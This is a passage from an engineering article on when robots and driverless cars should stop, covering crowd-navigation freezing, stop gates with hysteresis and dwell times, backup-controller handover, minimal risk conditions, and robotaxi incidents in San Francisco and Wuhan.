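Needless stops can also cause missed ones, because people learn to ignore an alarm or switch it off, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *NHTSA Complaint #11687450*, a Tesla owner describes switching off automatic emergency braking for a drive to prevent needless braking, and asks for a setting that would keep it off permanently. The US standard would forbid such a setting. Manufacturers may not offer a control that disables the system, with narrow exceptions such as police vehicles and towing, and the system must return to its normal mode each time the driver starts the car.

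A factory may have no such protection. With the detector whose stops are justified 0.9% of the time, an operator who has restarted the arm a hundred times without finding anything wrong may no longer check. If operators skip the check nine times out of ten and the danger is still there when they restart the arm, stops prevent only a tenth of the harm. The threshold for stopping then rises from 0.1% to 1%, just above 0.9%, so it is no longer worth stopping when this detector fires.

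Forbidding people to override the gate keeps it working, but also stops them from correcting a needless stop. Tesla's phantom braking was fairly harmless because drivers could override it by pressing the accelerator. Reducing false alarms, or showing the operator what triggered the stop, addresses the cause of the distrust.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot in a crowd can stop needlessly even when its sensors work perfectly. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot's surroundings become so complex that its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes unnecessary detours.

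One reason a robot stops is that its uncertainty about where people will be grows as it predicts further ahead. If its estimate of each person's velocity is accurate only to within 0.3 m/s, its prediction of their position three seconds ahead is accurate only to within 0.9 m. In a busy corridor, the areas that people might occupy soon merge and block the way. Risk also adds up across people. If the robot stops when the total risk of hitting someone exceeds 0.1%, it can pass one person at a risk of 0.02%, but passing six such people brings the total to about 0.12%, so it stops.

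Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone would otherwise walk, so better forecasts of each person's path don't necessarily prevent needless stops. If three people come down a corridor shoulder to shoulder, a perfect forecast that ignores the robot's effect on them shows no gap, although they would probably make room. Even if the stopping threshold is sensible, the planner overestimates the risk because it leaves out what people do to avoid a collision.

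The proposed remedy is to predict the people and the robot together. The method, *interacting Gaussian processes*, starts with a separate probability distribution over the possible paths of each person and of the robot. It multiplies these together, and then reduces the probability of any combination in which two paths come close. As Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, give it, the factor for each pair at each future moment is

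1 − α·exp(−d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, α sets the strength of the effect, and h sets the safety margin (this is not the limit h in the cumulative-sum test). With α = 1, 2h² = 0.5 and distances in metres, paths 0.2 m apart keep 33% of their probability at that moment, and paths 2 m apart keep 98%. The planner looks for the most probable combination of paths, in which the people may well part to let the robot through. The robot takes the first step of its path, then repeats the calculation with new observations.

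Trautman and colleagues tested this over 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to travel 6 m through the crowd. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than twice as often as the basic cooperative method, and more than three times as often as a cooperative version that also modelled where people were heading. At densities near one person per square metre, that version performed about as well as a person steering by remote control. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

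So a planner that is too cautious about people can also be more dangerous to them. In one run Trautman describes, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. The cafeteria trial is strong evidence for modelling cooperation, but its conditions were favourable. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, signs announced the robot, and an operator walked within a few metres of it, which probably affected how people moved.

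Later work shows that robots can freeze less without counting on cooperation. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) had the robot predict where it might get stuck and steer around those areas, which reduced freezing by more than 80% in challenging scenarios. In *HiCrowd* (2026), the robot follows the flow of pedestrians going its way. It froze less often than the alternatives in every test, even when the pedestrians were replayed recordings that couldn't react to it. However, this method works only if somebody is going in roughly the right direction.

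There is less evidence that more accurate prediction helps. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) tested a leading neural network for forecasting crowd movement on a real robot. The forecasts were accurate, but the robot was no safer or more efficient than when its planner used the assumption that each person would keep walking at their current velocity. This fits Trautman's view that forecasting errors aren't the main obstacle, at least in the laboratory crowds used in the 2023 study.

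*Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports that planners trained by reinforcement learning often freeze in crowds too, and that researchers try to prevent this by changing the rewards or teaching the robot to avoid congestion. Encouraging the robot to keep moving is risky if it comes to rely on people stepping aside. *TASC* (2026) warns that real pedestrians don't reliably do their share to avoid collisions, and that a widely used method that depends on them doing so fails when they don't.

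Some simulations make the people ignore the robot so that it can't succeed by barging through. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses one with 20 such people in a square 12 m across. This test can't show whether a robot would cooperate well with people, and its density is only 0.14 people per square metre, about a quarter of the level at which the reactive planner failed in the cafeteria. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities or test the robot in denser crowds than it was developed for. A low freezing rate in such a demonstration may not carry over to a packed railway platform.

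## Stop gates, hysteresis and the end of a halt

A robot that has stopped also needs a rule for starting again. A poor rule can undo the benefit of a good stop by restarting the robot a fraction of a second later, or by never restarting it.

### What a stop gate passes to the motors

A *stop gate* sits between the policy and the motors. In symbols,

u_motor = g·u_policy + (1 − g)·u_stop

Here u_policy is the policy's command, u_stop is a command that engineers chose in advance, and g is the state of the gate. A binary gate is either open (g = 1) or closed (g = 0). In a continuous gate, g can also take any value in between, so the robot can slow down without stopping.

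Spacecraft engineers use the binary form. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes a filter that predicts where the craft would be one time step later if it executed the main controller's command. If that state is safe, the filter passes the command on unchanged, and otherwise it substitutes one from a verified backup controller. A surprise gate switches in the same way, but its test compares the latest prediction error with a threshold.

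The choice of u_stop matters because a zero command has different effects depending on what the policy controls. Suppose an engineer leaves u_stop out and multiplies the policy's command by g. If the policy commands speeds, a closed gate means zero speed, and the arm brakes and holds its pose. If the policy commands motor torques, a closed gate means zero torque, and an arm without brakes goes limp. Even half closing the gate is a problem with torque commands, because an arm that needs 20 N·m to hold itself up will sink with only 10 N·m. If the policy commands positions, a closed gate makes the arm move to its zero position.

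The policy may also keep running while the gate is closed. If it follows a timed path at 0.5 m/s, a two-second halt leaves its target a metre ahead of the mug, and the arm lurches when the gate opens. A policy that outputs actions in chunks has a milder version of this problem, because it chose the remaining actions in its chunk based on the scene before the halt. The robot should discard the old commands and compute new ones before it moves again.

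### Chattering

Suppose the mug arm's monitor produces these scaled errors, one every 0.15 s:

| Reading | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, at 4 | go | stop | go | stop | go | stop | go | go |
| Halt above 4, release below 2 | go | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop | go |

With one threshold, the gate closes three times in under a second, although the error has hardly changed. This rapid switching is called *chattering*. With two thresholds, an arrangement called *hysteresis*, the gate closes once and stays closed until the error has clearly fallen. While the error is between 2 and 4, the arm stays as it was, either moving or stopped.

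Chattering can prevent the arm from stopping at all. The arm needs 0.2 s to brake from 0.5 m/s, but the single-threshold gate reopens after 0.15 s, when the arm is still moving at about 0.13 m/s, and the arm speeds up again. Over the 0.9 s after it first begins to brake, the arm travels about 28 cm towards whatever caused the error, whereas with hysteresis it stops after 5 cm.

The switching also makes the coffee slosh. The arm brakes and accelerates about 3.3 times a second, close to the natural sloshing rate of coffee in a mug 8 cm across (about 3.4 times a second), so each jolt adds to the wave. The motors and gears take the same alternating load. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) warns that such switching may be hard on actuators, and suggests blending some of the safe command into the ordinary one before the switch becomes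 necessary.

Chattering can happen even without noise. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, studied a small drone whose controller kept steering towards a forbidden area. A standard safety filter pushed the drone back each time, so it swung back and forth over an average of 16.3 cm. That filter makes the smallest correction needed for the next time step. The new one simulates what the controller will do over the next ten steps and keeps the total correction small, so it intervenes earlier and more gently. This cut the swing to 3.6 cm.

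Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also explain why chattering can undermine a safety proof. The proof relies on a model of how the drone responds to commands. Engineers usually fit such models to data without very rapid command changes, so a chattering drone may move in ways its model doesn't describe. Penalising every abrupt command would smooth the motion but would also interfere with safe, quick manoeuvres.

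Hysteresis works well against chattering caused by noise. It helps less when a policy keeps returning to the same obstacle, because the arm still stops, restarts and hits the obstacle again, only more slowly.

### How wide the gap should be

The upper threshold comes from weighing missed stops against needless ones, as in the previous section. The lower threshold depends on the noise. Suppose something keeps pushing on the arm so that z averages 4, with the usual spread of 1. A reading falls below 2 by chance about 2.3% of the time. The gate then reopens after about 1.5 seconds on average at 30 readings a second, and after 44 ms at 1,000 readings a second. A gap of two spreads is therefore much too narrow for a fast force sensor.

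Lowering the release threshold to 1 helps, but not enough. A reading still falls below 1 about 0.13% of the time, so at 1,000 readings a second the gate reopens after about 0.7 seconds on average.

Averaging is a better way to widen the gap relative to the noise. The mean of 16 independent readings has a quarter of the spread, so the gap from 4 to 2 becomes eight spreads wide, and noise that follows a bell curve will practically never cross it. The average takes 16 ms to fill. That delay would be undesirable at the start of a halt but hardly matters at the end, so the gate can close on single readings and reopen on the average. It should average the sizes of the errors and ignore their signs, because the errors could otherwise cancel out when a trapped person pushes back and forth.

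*Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning* (Sawada and Tani, 2026) compared one threshold with two in a gate that controlled a robot's learning, not its movement. Sawada and Tani taught a two-armed humanoid three repeating movements by guiding its arms. The robot's network learned quickly when its predictions fitted recent experience badly and slowly when they fitted well. In tests on recorded lessons of 6,000 updates each, the signal measuring this fit crossed a single threshold an average of 718 times per lesson. With separate thresholds for speeding up and slowing down, the network switched between fast and slow learning only 54 times. The share of updates at in-between learning rates fell from 19.3% to 4.7%.

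The second threshold probably wasn't the only reason for the improvement. The two-threshold gate also switched only when the signal was moving in the right direction, and even then only with a certain probability, so brief crossings often had no effect.

The same experiment included thresholds outside the signal's range, which was about −9.5 to −6.5 on Sawada and Tani's logarithmic scale. With the upper threshold at −6, the robot failed to keep its three movements, probably because learning could hardly ever speed up again after it slowed. With the lower threshold at −10, learning probably almost never slowed down, and the robot kept few movements that it hadn't practised recently. A stop gate can get stuck in the same way if its release threshold is lower than any error the arm produces in ordinary use.

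### Holding still without going limp

Nagarjuna and Karnam (2026) propose a binary gate of this kind in *The Sensation Modulating Network*. The gate closes when the prediction error exceeds a threshold and reopens when the error falls below half that threshold. If the threshold is 4, for example, the halt ends when the error falls below 2. The paper presents a theory of cognition, and they make no claims in it about preventing injuries. They argue that a body must be able to stop and attend to something before its experience can be about an object.

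They call this ability to stop *haltability*, meaning that the body actively holds a pose. They model each joint with two muscles that can only pull, like the ones that bend and straighten an elbow. While the gate is open, one muscle drives the joint towards its target. When the gate closes, both muscles receive the same moderate activation and pull against each other, which stiffens the joint. A limp joint also ends up motionless after it falls, but it doesn't resist a push. The nearest equivalent in an ordinary robot is holding position with the motors powered.

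The published equations don't quite produce this. If the two pulls are equal, they cancel, leaving only damping and a spring that draws the joint towards a neutral angle. A joint that halts anywhere else would drift back towards that angle. To hold an arbitrary pose, the muscles would have to pull unequally, or the neutral angle would have to change to the joint's angle when the halt began.

The model also includes an "alert energy", which builds up with muscle load and surprise, then fades. This energy makes the joint respond faster after a halt. In simulation, the joint took 121 to 172 ms to start towards a new target in the opposite direction, compared with 311 ms for a model without alert energy. But the equations multiply the command in the new direction by a factor that grows with alert energy, so the simulation mostly confirms that the program works as specified. An extra-strong restart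 could also be a drawback for a robot that has just bumped into somebody.

In another simulation, the model held its position against an object for 1.51 seconds at a stretch, compared with 0.26 seconds for a simple rhythmic controller, which shows that the equations can produce a sustained halt. For sensor changes of the same size, the error signal behind the gate was only 2.2 times as large when the world had moved as when the body had, compared with 1.58 times without any prediction. With so small a difference, a gate sensitive enough to catch outside events would often close in response to the robot's own movements. Nagarjuna and Karnam describe their simulations as existence proofs and did not use them to measure collisions, contact forces or the best ratio between the two thresholds.

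### A gate that closes by degrees

Grinberg, Schleisman and colleagues (2026), in *From S3Q Theory to Implementation*, use a continuous gate in a proposed design for machine consciousness. (S3Q stands for "Simulated, Situated, Structurally Coherent".) The amount of suppression s rises smoothly with the surprise ε:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(ε − θ)))

u_motor = (1 − s)·u_policy

The gate is half closed when ε = θ, and κ sets how sharply it closes around that point. A second signal can close it further, for example while the machine simulates an action without carrying it out.

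With θ = 4 and κ = 2, the first six readings in the table above would set the mug arm's speed to between 0.18 and 0.32 m/s, and the last would bring it back to 0.49 m/s. The arm never jolts to a halt, so it is less likely to spill the coffee, but it also never fully stops. Even at ε = 6 it moves forward at 9 mm/s, which is enough to keep squeezing a trapped hand. Raising κ brings the arm closer to a full stop, but it also brings back the chattering, because a steep enough curve is nearly a single threshold. A robot could combine the two approaches by slowing down continuously at moderate surprise and closing a binary gate with hysteresis at high surprise.

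The S3Q design takes ε from the object in view that is most surprising relative to the model's confidence, so one flapping curtain would slow the whole robot. The robot also predicts whether the outcome will be good or bad, which is meant to deal with harmless surprises. Moderate surprise makes the robot hesitate. When the surprise is large, the robot withdraws if the predicted outcome is bad, and opens the gate and explores if it is neutral or good.

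The rule for exploring conflicts with the gate's formula. Suppression in the full formula is the larger of the surprise signal and the second signal, so lowering the second can't open a gate that surprise has closed. The choice between exploring and withdrawing also has no memory, so if the predicted outcome hovers around the boundary, the robot could chatter between behaviours, approaching an object, retreating and approaching again. Grinberg and colleagues list results that would refute their design but report no tests of it.

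### Waiting before restarting

Engineers can also limit switching directly by requiring a minimum time between switches, called the *dwell time*. Switching rapidly between two controllers can make a machine unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. In mathematical models, the gaps between switches can even shrink so that infinitely many switches fit into a finite time, which is called *Zeno behaviour*. A real gate that checks its sensor 1,000 times a second can't switch more often than that, but switching at that rate would still be a problem.

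A strict minimum isn't always necessary. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that switching among stable linear systems is safe from this instability if it is slow enough on average. The number of switches N in any period of length T must satisfy

N ≤ N₀ + T/τ

where N₀ allows for a short burst and τ is the average dwell time. With N₀ = 2 and τ = 5 s, a gate could switch at most four times in ten seconds, enough for two complete halts. They also showed that a form of hysteresis based on ratios can produce switching this slow. Releasing at half the halt threshold is a ratio rule too, though their result concerns a different arrangement, in which a supervisor chooses among several controllers.

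A dwell time that guarantees stability when it is a strict minimum between switches may not guarantee it when it is only an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025) give a counterexample in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*. An engineer who has shown that an arm is stable with at least half a second between switches therefore can't assume that it will stay stable when switches come in bursts but still average half a second apart.

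These theorems treat all switches alike, but a stop gate should impose a minimum waiting time only while it is closed. A minimum time in the open state would prevent the arm from halting just after it restarted, when it is most likely to hit the same obstacle again. The theorems also assume that each controller is stable by itself, which nobody has proved for most learned policies.

A fixed wait can run out while the cause of the halt is still there. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) instead hands control back to a learned controller only after the risk has stayed acceptable for T seconds, and any unacceptable reading restarts the count. The paper proves that its guarantee that the robot eventually reaches its goal still holds with this condition added.

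With a noisy sensor, such a rule can take much longer than T. Suppose the mug arm has to stay below z = 2 for 0.1 s, or 100 readings in a row. Even when nothing is touching it, each reading has a 4.6% chance of exceeding 2, so the arm would wait about 2.3 seconds on average for an unbroken run. Applying the timer to averaged readings avoids most of that wait.

### Returning control from a backup controller

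Stopping is a simple case of switching a machine to a backup controller, and engineers have studied in some detail how to switch back. In the *Simplex architecture*, a decision module switches between a fast but unproven controller, which normally drives the robot, and a slower, well-understood one, which takes over near the edge of the safe region.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, built one for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path along a pavement. They ran about 1.2 million simulations from different starting positions to find out how long the backup needs to return the robot to the path. The slowest recovery took 12.45 seconds, so they used that as the dwell time. The backup therefore drives for at least that long after every takeover, even when it returns the robot to the path in two seconds. At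 its top speed of 0.5 m/s, it covers over 6 m in that time.

On a simulated track with sharp corners, the robot strayed up to 1.38 m from the path under the learned controller alone and averaged 0.73 m/s. With the backup, it strayed at most 0.71 m, which was within its limit, and averaged 0.49 m/s, about a third slower. When Jäger and colleagues substituted a deliberately undertrained controller, the robot strayed up to 0.94 m, although the worst case estimated from simulations was 0.68 m. Those simulations had not included corners that sharp. A dwell time taken from the worst simulated case could be too short for the same reason.

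Other designs end a halt when measurements show that the robot is ready, rather than after a fixed time. *SOTER* (2018) gives control back only in a "safer" region well inside the safe one, which is hysteresis applied to the robot's situation. For instance, a mug arm might stop when a hand comes within 0.95 m and restart only when the hand is 1.2 m away. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) also uses the safety margin's rate of change, and returns control if the margin would last at least m more time steps at that rate. If the margin changes by 0.5 m/s, a step lasts 0.01 s and m is 10, the margin has to be at least 5 cm. According to the paper, a stricter rule could leave the backup in charge longer than necessary.

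That paper treats the return rule as a matter of convenience rather than safety, because if control returns too early, the decision module takes it away again before anything happens. This reasoning holds for a gate that acts on predicted harm, but a surprise gate often closes only after contact. If such a gate reopens too early, it won't close again until the arm has hit the person a second time. The release rule is therefore part of a surprise gate's safety case, and designers can't adopt a convenient rule from Simplex without checking for this risk.

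*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, for the problem it studies, some optimal switching rule depends only on the machine's present state. This is a theoretical argument against giving a gate memory, and so apparently against hysteresis, which makes the gate's response at z = 3 depend on its past. But the result applies when the controller knows the state completely, whereas a noisy error reveals only part of the situation. Designers can also count the gate's position, or the time since the last bad reading, as part of the state, as the behaviour-tree paper does with its timer.

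### Latches

A latch removes the automatic return. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes *recovery controllers*, which give control back as soon as possible, from *reversionary controllers*, which take over for the rest of the task. A latched stop is closer to the second kind, except that the task remains unfinished until a person resets the robot. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which tested its switching rule in a flight simulator, avoids the question of return by considering only backups that keep control to the end.

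A latch holds the halt until a person resets it, so the robot can't chatter or restart an arm into a hazard by itself. But that person may stop checking if most halts are needless. Whether to use a latch can depend on what is at stake. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) suggests that a robot might retry by itself after a failed grasp in simulation, while the same failure with a fragile object in a real gripper might call for an immediate pause and a person's confirmation. A full mug of coffee near somebody's hand probably calls for the same caution as the fragile object.

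### When only movement would end the surprise

If a gate keeps the robot halted until the error falls, the halt can last forever. Suppose the arm halts because its own gripper is blocking the camera's view of the mug. The image will keep differing from the prediction until the arm moves, but the gate won't let the arm move while they differ.

Nagarjuna and Karnam's model has the same problem in a purer form. Its sensor responds most strongly to an object straight ahead, and the response falls off to either side in a bell curve. The model revises its estimate of where the object is only when a small change in that estimate would change the predicted reading. Suppose the object vanishes while the body is facing it exactly. The reading drops from its maximum to zero, and the gate closes. But the top of a bell curve is flat, so the estimate doesn't change and the error never shrinks. Turning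 slightly to one side would put the estimate on the slope of the curve and let the model start learning again, but the closed gate prevents the turn.

A programming mistake can also cause this. If the robot's model receives the policy's commands instead of the commands that pass through the gate, it predicts that a halted arm will be moving at 0.5 m/s. The arm is standing still, so the halt itself keeps the error high.

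After a halt, the robot can make a small movement to gather information. The mug arm should move backwards along the path it has just travelled, or move only the camera if the camera can turn separately, because moving forwards could press harder on a trapped hand. At 0.02 m/s, the arm can stop within about 2 mm, but if the hand resists with 30 N per millimetre, moving 2 mm forwards adds about 60 N. If the arm had already stopped with 120 N on the hand, the force would then exceed the 140 N limit for a trapped hand. If a few small movements don't reduce the error, it makes sense to call a person.

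### When the model gets used to the hazard

The opposite failure is more dangerous. The error can disappear at once when the robot stops against an obstacle, or gradually if its model keeps learning.

The update rule of Nagarjuna and Karnam shows how long this takes. While the sensor reading stays constant, their model changes its prediction at a rate proportional to the remaining error r, with a learning rate κ. The error then shrinks exponentially:

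r(t) = r₀·e^(−κt)

Suppose the mug arm learns in this way and has stopped against a shelf that pushes back with a steady 5 N. With a normal spread of 0.5 N, z starts at 10. If κ is 0.5 per second, z falls to the release threshold of 2 after ln(10/2)/0.5, or about 3.2 seconds. The gate then opens and the arm pushes into the shelf again. Hysteresis only delays the restart, and a wider gap between the thresholds only lengthens the delay. In the theory, this decline in error counts as mastery of the sensor, which is reasonable for learning about the world but a bad reason to resume pushing.

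Combining a stop gate with Sawada and Tani's learning gate would make the problem worse. High surprise would both stop the arm and speed up the model's learning, so the model would adapt to the hazard fastest while the arm was pressed against it.

Engineers could freeze the model during a halt, but that brings back the first failure. If somebody has put a harmless vase on the table, a frozen model's error will stay high for as long as the vase is there. Engineers can't tell from the size of the error whether the model has adapted to the change or the world has gone back to normal.

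Some sensors can show whether the hazard is still present. After 3.2 seconds the model predicts 4 N, which is close enough to the wrist sensor's reading to open the gate, but that reading is still 5 N. A gate that reopens only when the measured force has dropped, whatever the model predicts, would keep the arm still. This works when the designer knows which quantity indicates the hazard, as with contact. A surprising camera image may have no such quantity, so a latch is safer in that case.

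A policy that computes its actions only from the latest image is likely to repeat the movement that caused the halt if the image hasn't changed. A robot that restarts by itself should therefore first back away or plan a different route, and it should count its attempts. The mug arm, for example, might restart twice after halting near the same spot and latch on the third halt. It could still hit a person in its way three times, so even this rule is suitable only where a single hit does no harm.

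## When stopping is the more dangerous choice

A latch suits the mug arm because the arm's motors or brakes can hold it still until somebody comes. A two-legged robot may fall over while it waits, and a driverless car may be waiting in the middle of a busy road. For machines like these, stopping is not always safer than carrying on, so a more sensitive surprise detector can make things worse by causing more stops.

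The earlier rule for when to stop left out any harm that the stop itself causes. Let q be the probability of such harm and C_new its cost. As before, p is the probability that carrying on causes harm and e is the fraction of that harm that stopping prevents. Stopping is worthwhile if

e·p·C_harm > q·C_new + (1 − p)·C_stop

Suppose a walking robot has a 1% chance of injuring someone if it carries on, any kind of stop would prevent that injury, and an injury is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. If a needless stop counts as 1 unit of harm, carrying on has an expected harm of 10. If the robot cuts its own power, it falls, and we can assume that one such fall in 20 injures somebody. Cutting the power then has an expected harm of about 51, including 1 for the stop itself, so the robot shouldn't do it. If it can crouch instead, with a 0.1% chance of hurting anyone, the expected harm is about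 2, so crouching is much better than carrying on. The danger that set off the alarm is the same in both cases, so a better detector wouldn't settle whether the robot should stop.

### Safe states and minimal risk conditions

A *safe state* is a condition in which a machine can remain without unacceptable risk. For the mug arm, standing still with its brakes locked usually qualifies. A safe state can also be temporary. Hovering may be safe for a drone, but only until the battery runs low.

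The equivalent term for automated vehicles is the *minimal risk condition*. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a driver or automated system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip can't continue. Stanford CIS (2022) describes it as basically where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. The movement that brings the vehicle to this condition is the *minimal risk manoeuvre*. ASN's *Systèmes de transport intelligents*, a summary of the standard ISO 23793-1, gives the two simplest types as stopping in a straight line and stopping in the lane.

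The BSI definition requires only that the manoeuvre aim to reduce the risk, despite the word "minimal". A car whose cameras fail on a fast road could therefore meet the definition by stopping in its lane, without being in a safe state. Suppose the next car is travelling at 80 km/h, its driver takes 1.5 s to react, and it brakes at 6 m/s². It needs about 75 m to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until the next car is 50 m away, they collide at about 62 km/h.

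The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has been pushing for four years to add a minimum requirement to the definition in SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation. A level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it simply pauses in an active lane until remote help arrives, in a way no human driver would.

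With a floor, a car with failed steering would sometimes be unable to reach a minimal risk condition at all. That seems right, because somebody would then have to record the event as a failure. New UN rules on driverless systems may leave a gap here. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering body SAE commented in April 2026 that the draft rules would require manufacturers to report a failure to reach the condition, but not a stop that reached it in an unsafe place. A proposed guidance text, also on GlobalAutoRegs, lists possible end states, from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

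The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to a United Nations notice (2026), they will become binding unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organisations object within six months of 30 July 2026.

### The case for stopping first

Industrial robots have traditionally stopped by default, for good reasons. A circuit that brakes the joints and cuts the power has few parts, so engineers can test it thoroughly. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, from a study group at the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) explain that the most important safety functions on industrial robots typically have to reach performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By contrast, the neural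 network in SafePR, which chose between two ways of withdrawing from a contact, misclassified one clamping case in five.

Stopping also relies less on the robot's judgement. A large prediction error means that the robot's model was wrong about something. If the robot uses the same model to plan a retreat, it may hit a person it hasn't detected. A stop can go wrong too, but the robot travels only its stopping distance.

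The Cruise collision is the most persuasive case for this view. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over out of traffic. So it moved off again with the woman beneath it and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. Cruise described the error in a November recall report to NHTSA covering 950 cars, and changed the software so that the cars would stay stopped after a similar crash.

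The first stop was correct, and the error was moving again. Pulling over is often the better choice after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in its lane can cause another crash. But that choice depended on classifying the first crash correctly, and the car had no independent check for a person underneath before it moved. A cruder rule of staying still after any contact with a pedestrian would have been much safer in this case.

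### The case for a graded response

Supporters of graded responses reply that stopping is also an action, and that its consequences depend on where the robot is and what it is doing. They want the robot to choose among responses such as slowing down, retreating, finishing its current step, or setting down its load. Slowing down is an easy way to gain time, since the mug arm needs only 1.2 cm to stop at 0.1 m/s, compared with 10 cm at 0.5 m/s. Agility Robotics takes this graded approach with its humanoid, Digit 5. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, quotes the company's chief technology officer as saying that the robot chooses among mitigations "depending on exactly what sort of human presence is detected".

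The drawback is that each response needs more of the robot to be working. Slowing down needs a working speed controller, retreating needs a clear path, and setting down a load needs a surface and a way to check that nobody's hand is on it. The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because a robot can try a graded response first and fall back on a simple stop if that fails. They mainly disagree about how often the robot will classify its situation correctly and how bad a simple stop would be. Two robotaxi incidents show that a simple stop can be quite bad.

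### Robotaxis halted in traffic

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator how its robotaxis responded. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. This worked without notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers slowed down, so some cars stayed at their junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

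Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and somebody had to retrieve it after the rest (at most 63). Waymo points out that ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour caused some of the stops, so the total overstates how many stops dark signals caused.

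Waymo and the city describe the effect on emergency services differently. Waymo's filing mentions two cars that first responders had to move themselves. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative conceded a "small number of instances" of obstructing first responders' vehicles. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called the company's first-responder hotline 31 times and at least once waited on hold for 53 minutes. At a hearing in March, a city supervisor showed video of what he described as fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymos (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). These accounts are compatible, since a car can delay a fire engine without first responders having to move it. SFCTA, the city's transport authority,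 records that Waymo apologised and agreed with officials that robotaxi companies rely too much on first responders to clear disabled cars.

These cars mostly stopped in the wrong place, and many of them probably waited needlessly. A car should stop at a dark junction but not stay there. One car that waits 20 seconds for confirmation does little harm, and the trouble came from hundreds of cars doing so at once. Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute. They can keep up with 35 requests a minute, but at 50 the queue grows by ten every minute, so after half an hour a new request has 300 ahead of it and waits seven and a half minutes. You couldn't predict this from the rate of needless stops measured on single cars on ordinary days, because one power cut makes every car in the area uncertain at once.

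Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's remedies partly fit his view. The company set up an alert for sudden rises in requests, and it now marks regions that have lost power so that the cars ask less often. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced the confirmation rule out of caution during early deployment and is adapting it to its current fleet size. But letting the cars proceed more readily raises the risk that one will drive into a junction when it shouldn't.

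A larger failure followed in China on 31 March 2026. At 8:57 p.m., police in Wuhan began receiving reports that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads (Caixin Global, 2026). At least 100 had stopped, some on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The doors could open, but a traffic officer cited by GDN Online said some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, though *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped cars being hit from behind.

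Police blamed a suspected system failure. EVMagz reports that Apollo Go's customer service told local media the network was at fault. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggest that a communication or software fault triggered a "safe stop" across the fleet. If they are right, the cars stopped in the wrong place because of a fault unrelated to the road around them. A car that loses its network but still has working cameras and brakes could drive to the next lay-by. Someone who favours stopping first could answer that a car with an unexplained fault shouldn't rely on its own diagnosis, and that 100 stationary cars apparently injured nobody. The investigation's findings matter because a lost connection would justify driving on to a better place, but a fault in the driving software might not.

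### Why legged robots fall

Cutting the power leaves a car where it is, but a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. A rigid object stands if its centre of mass lies above the area enclosed by its points of support. While a robot walks, its centre of mass moves outside that area for part of each stride, and the next step stops it from falling. If the robot loses power and its joints have no brakes, its knees fold. If brakes lock the joints, the robot becomes rigid and tips over unless it was balanced at that moment.

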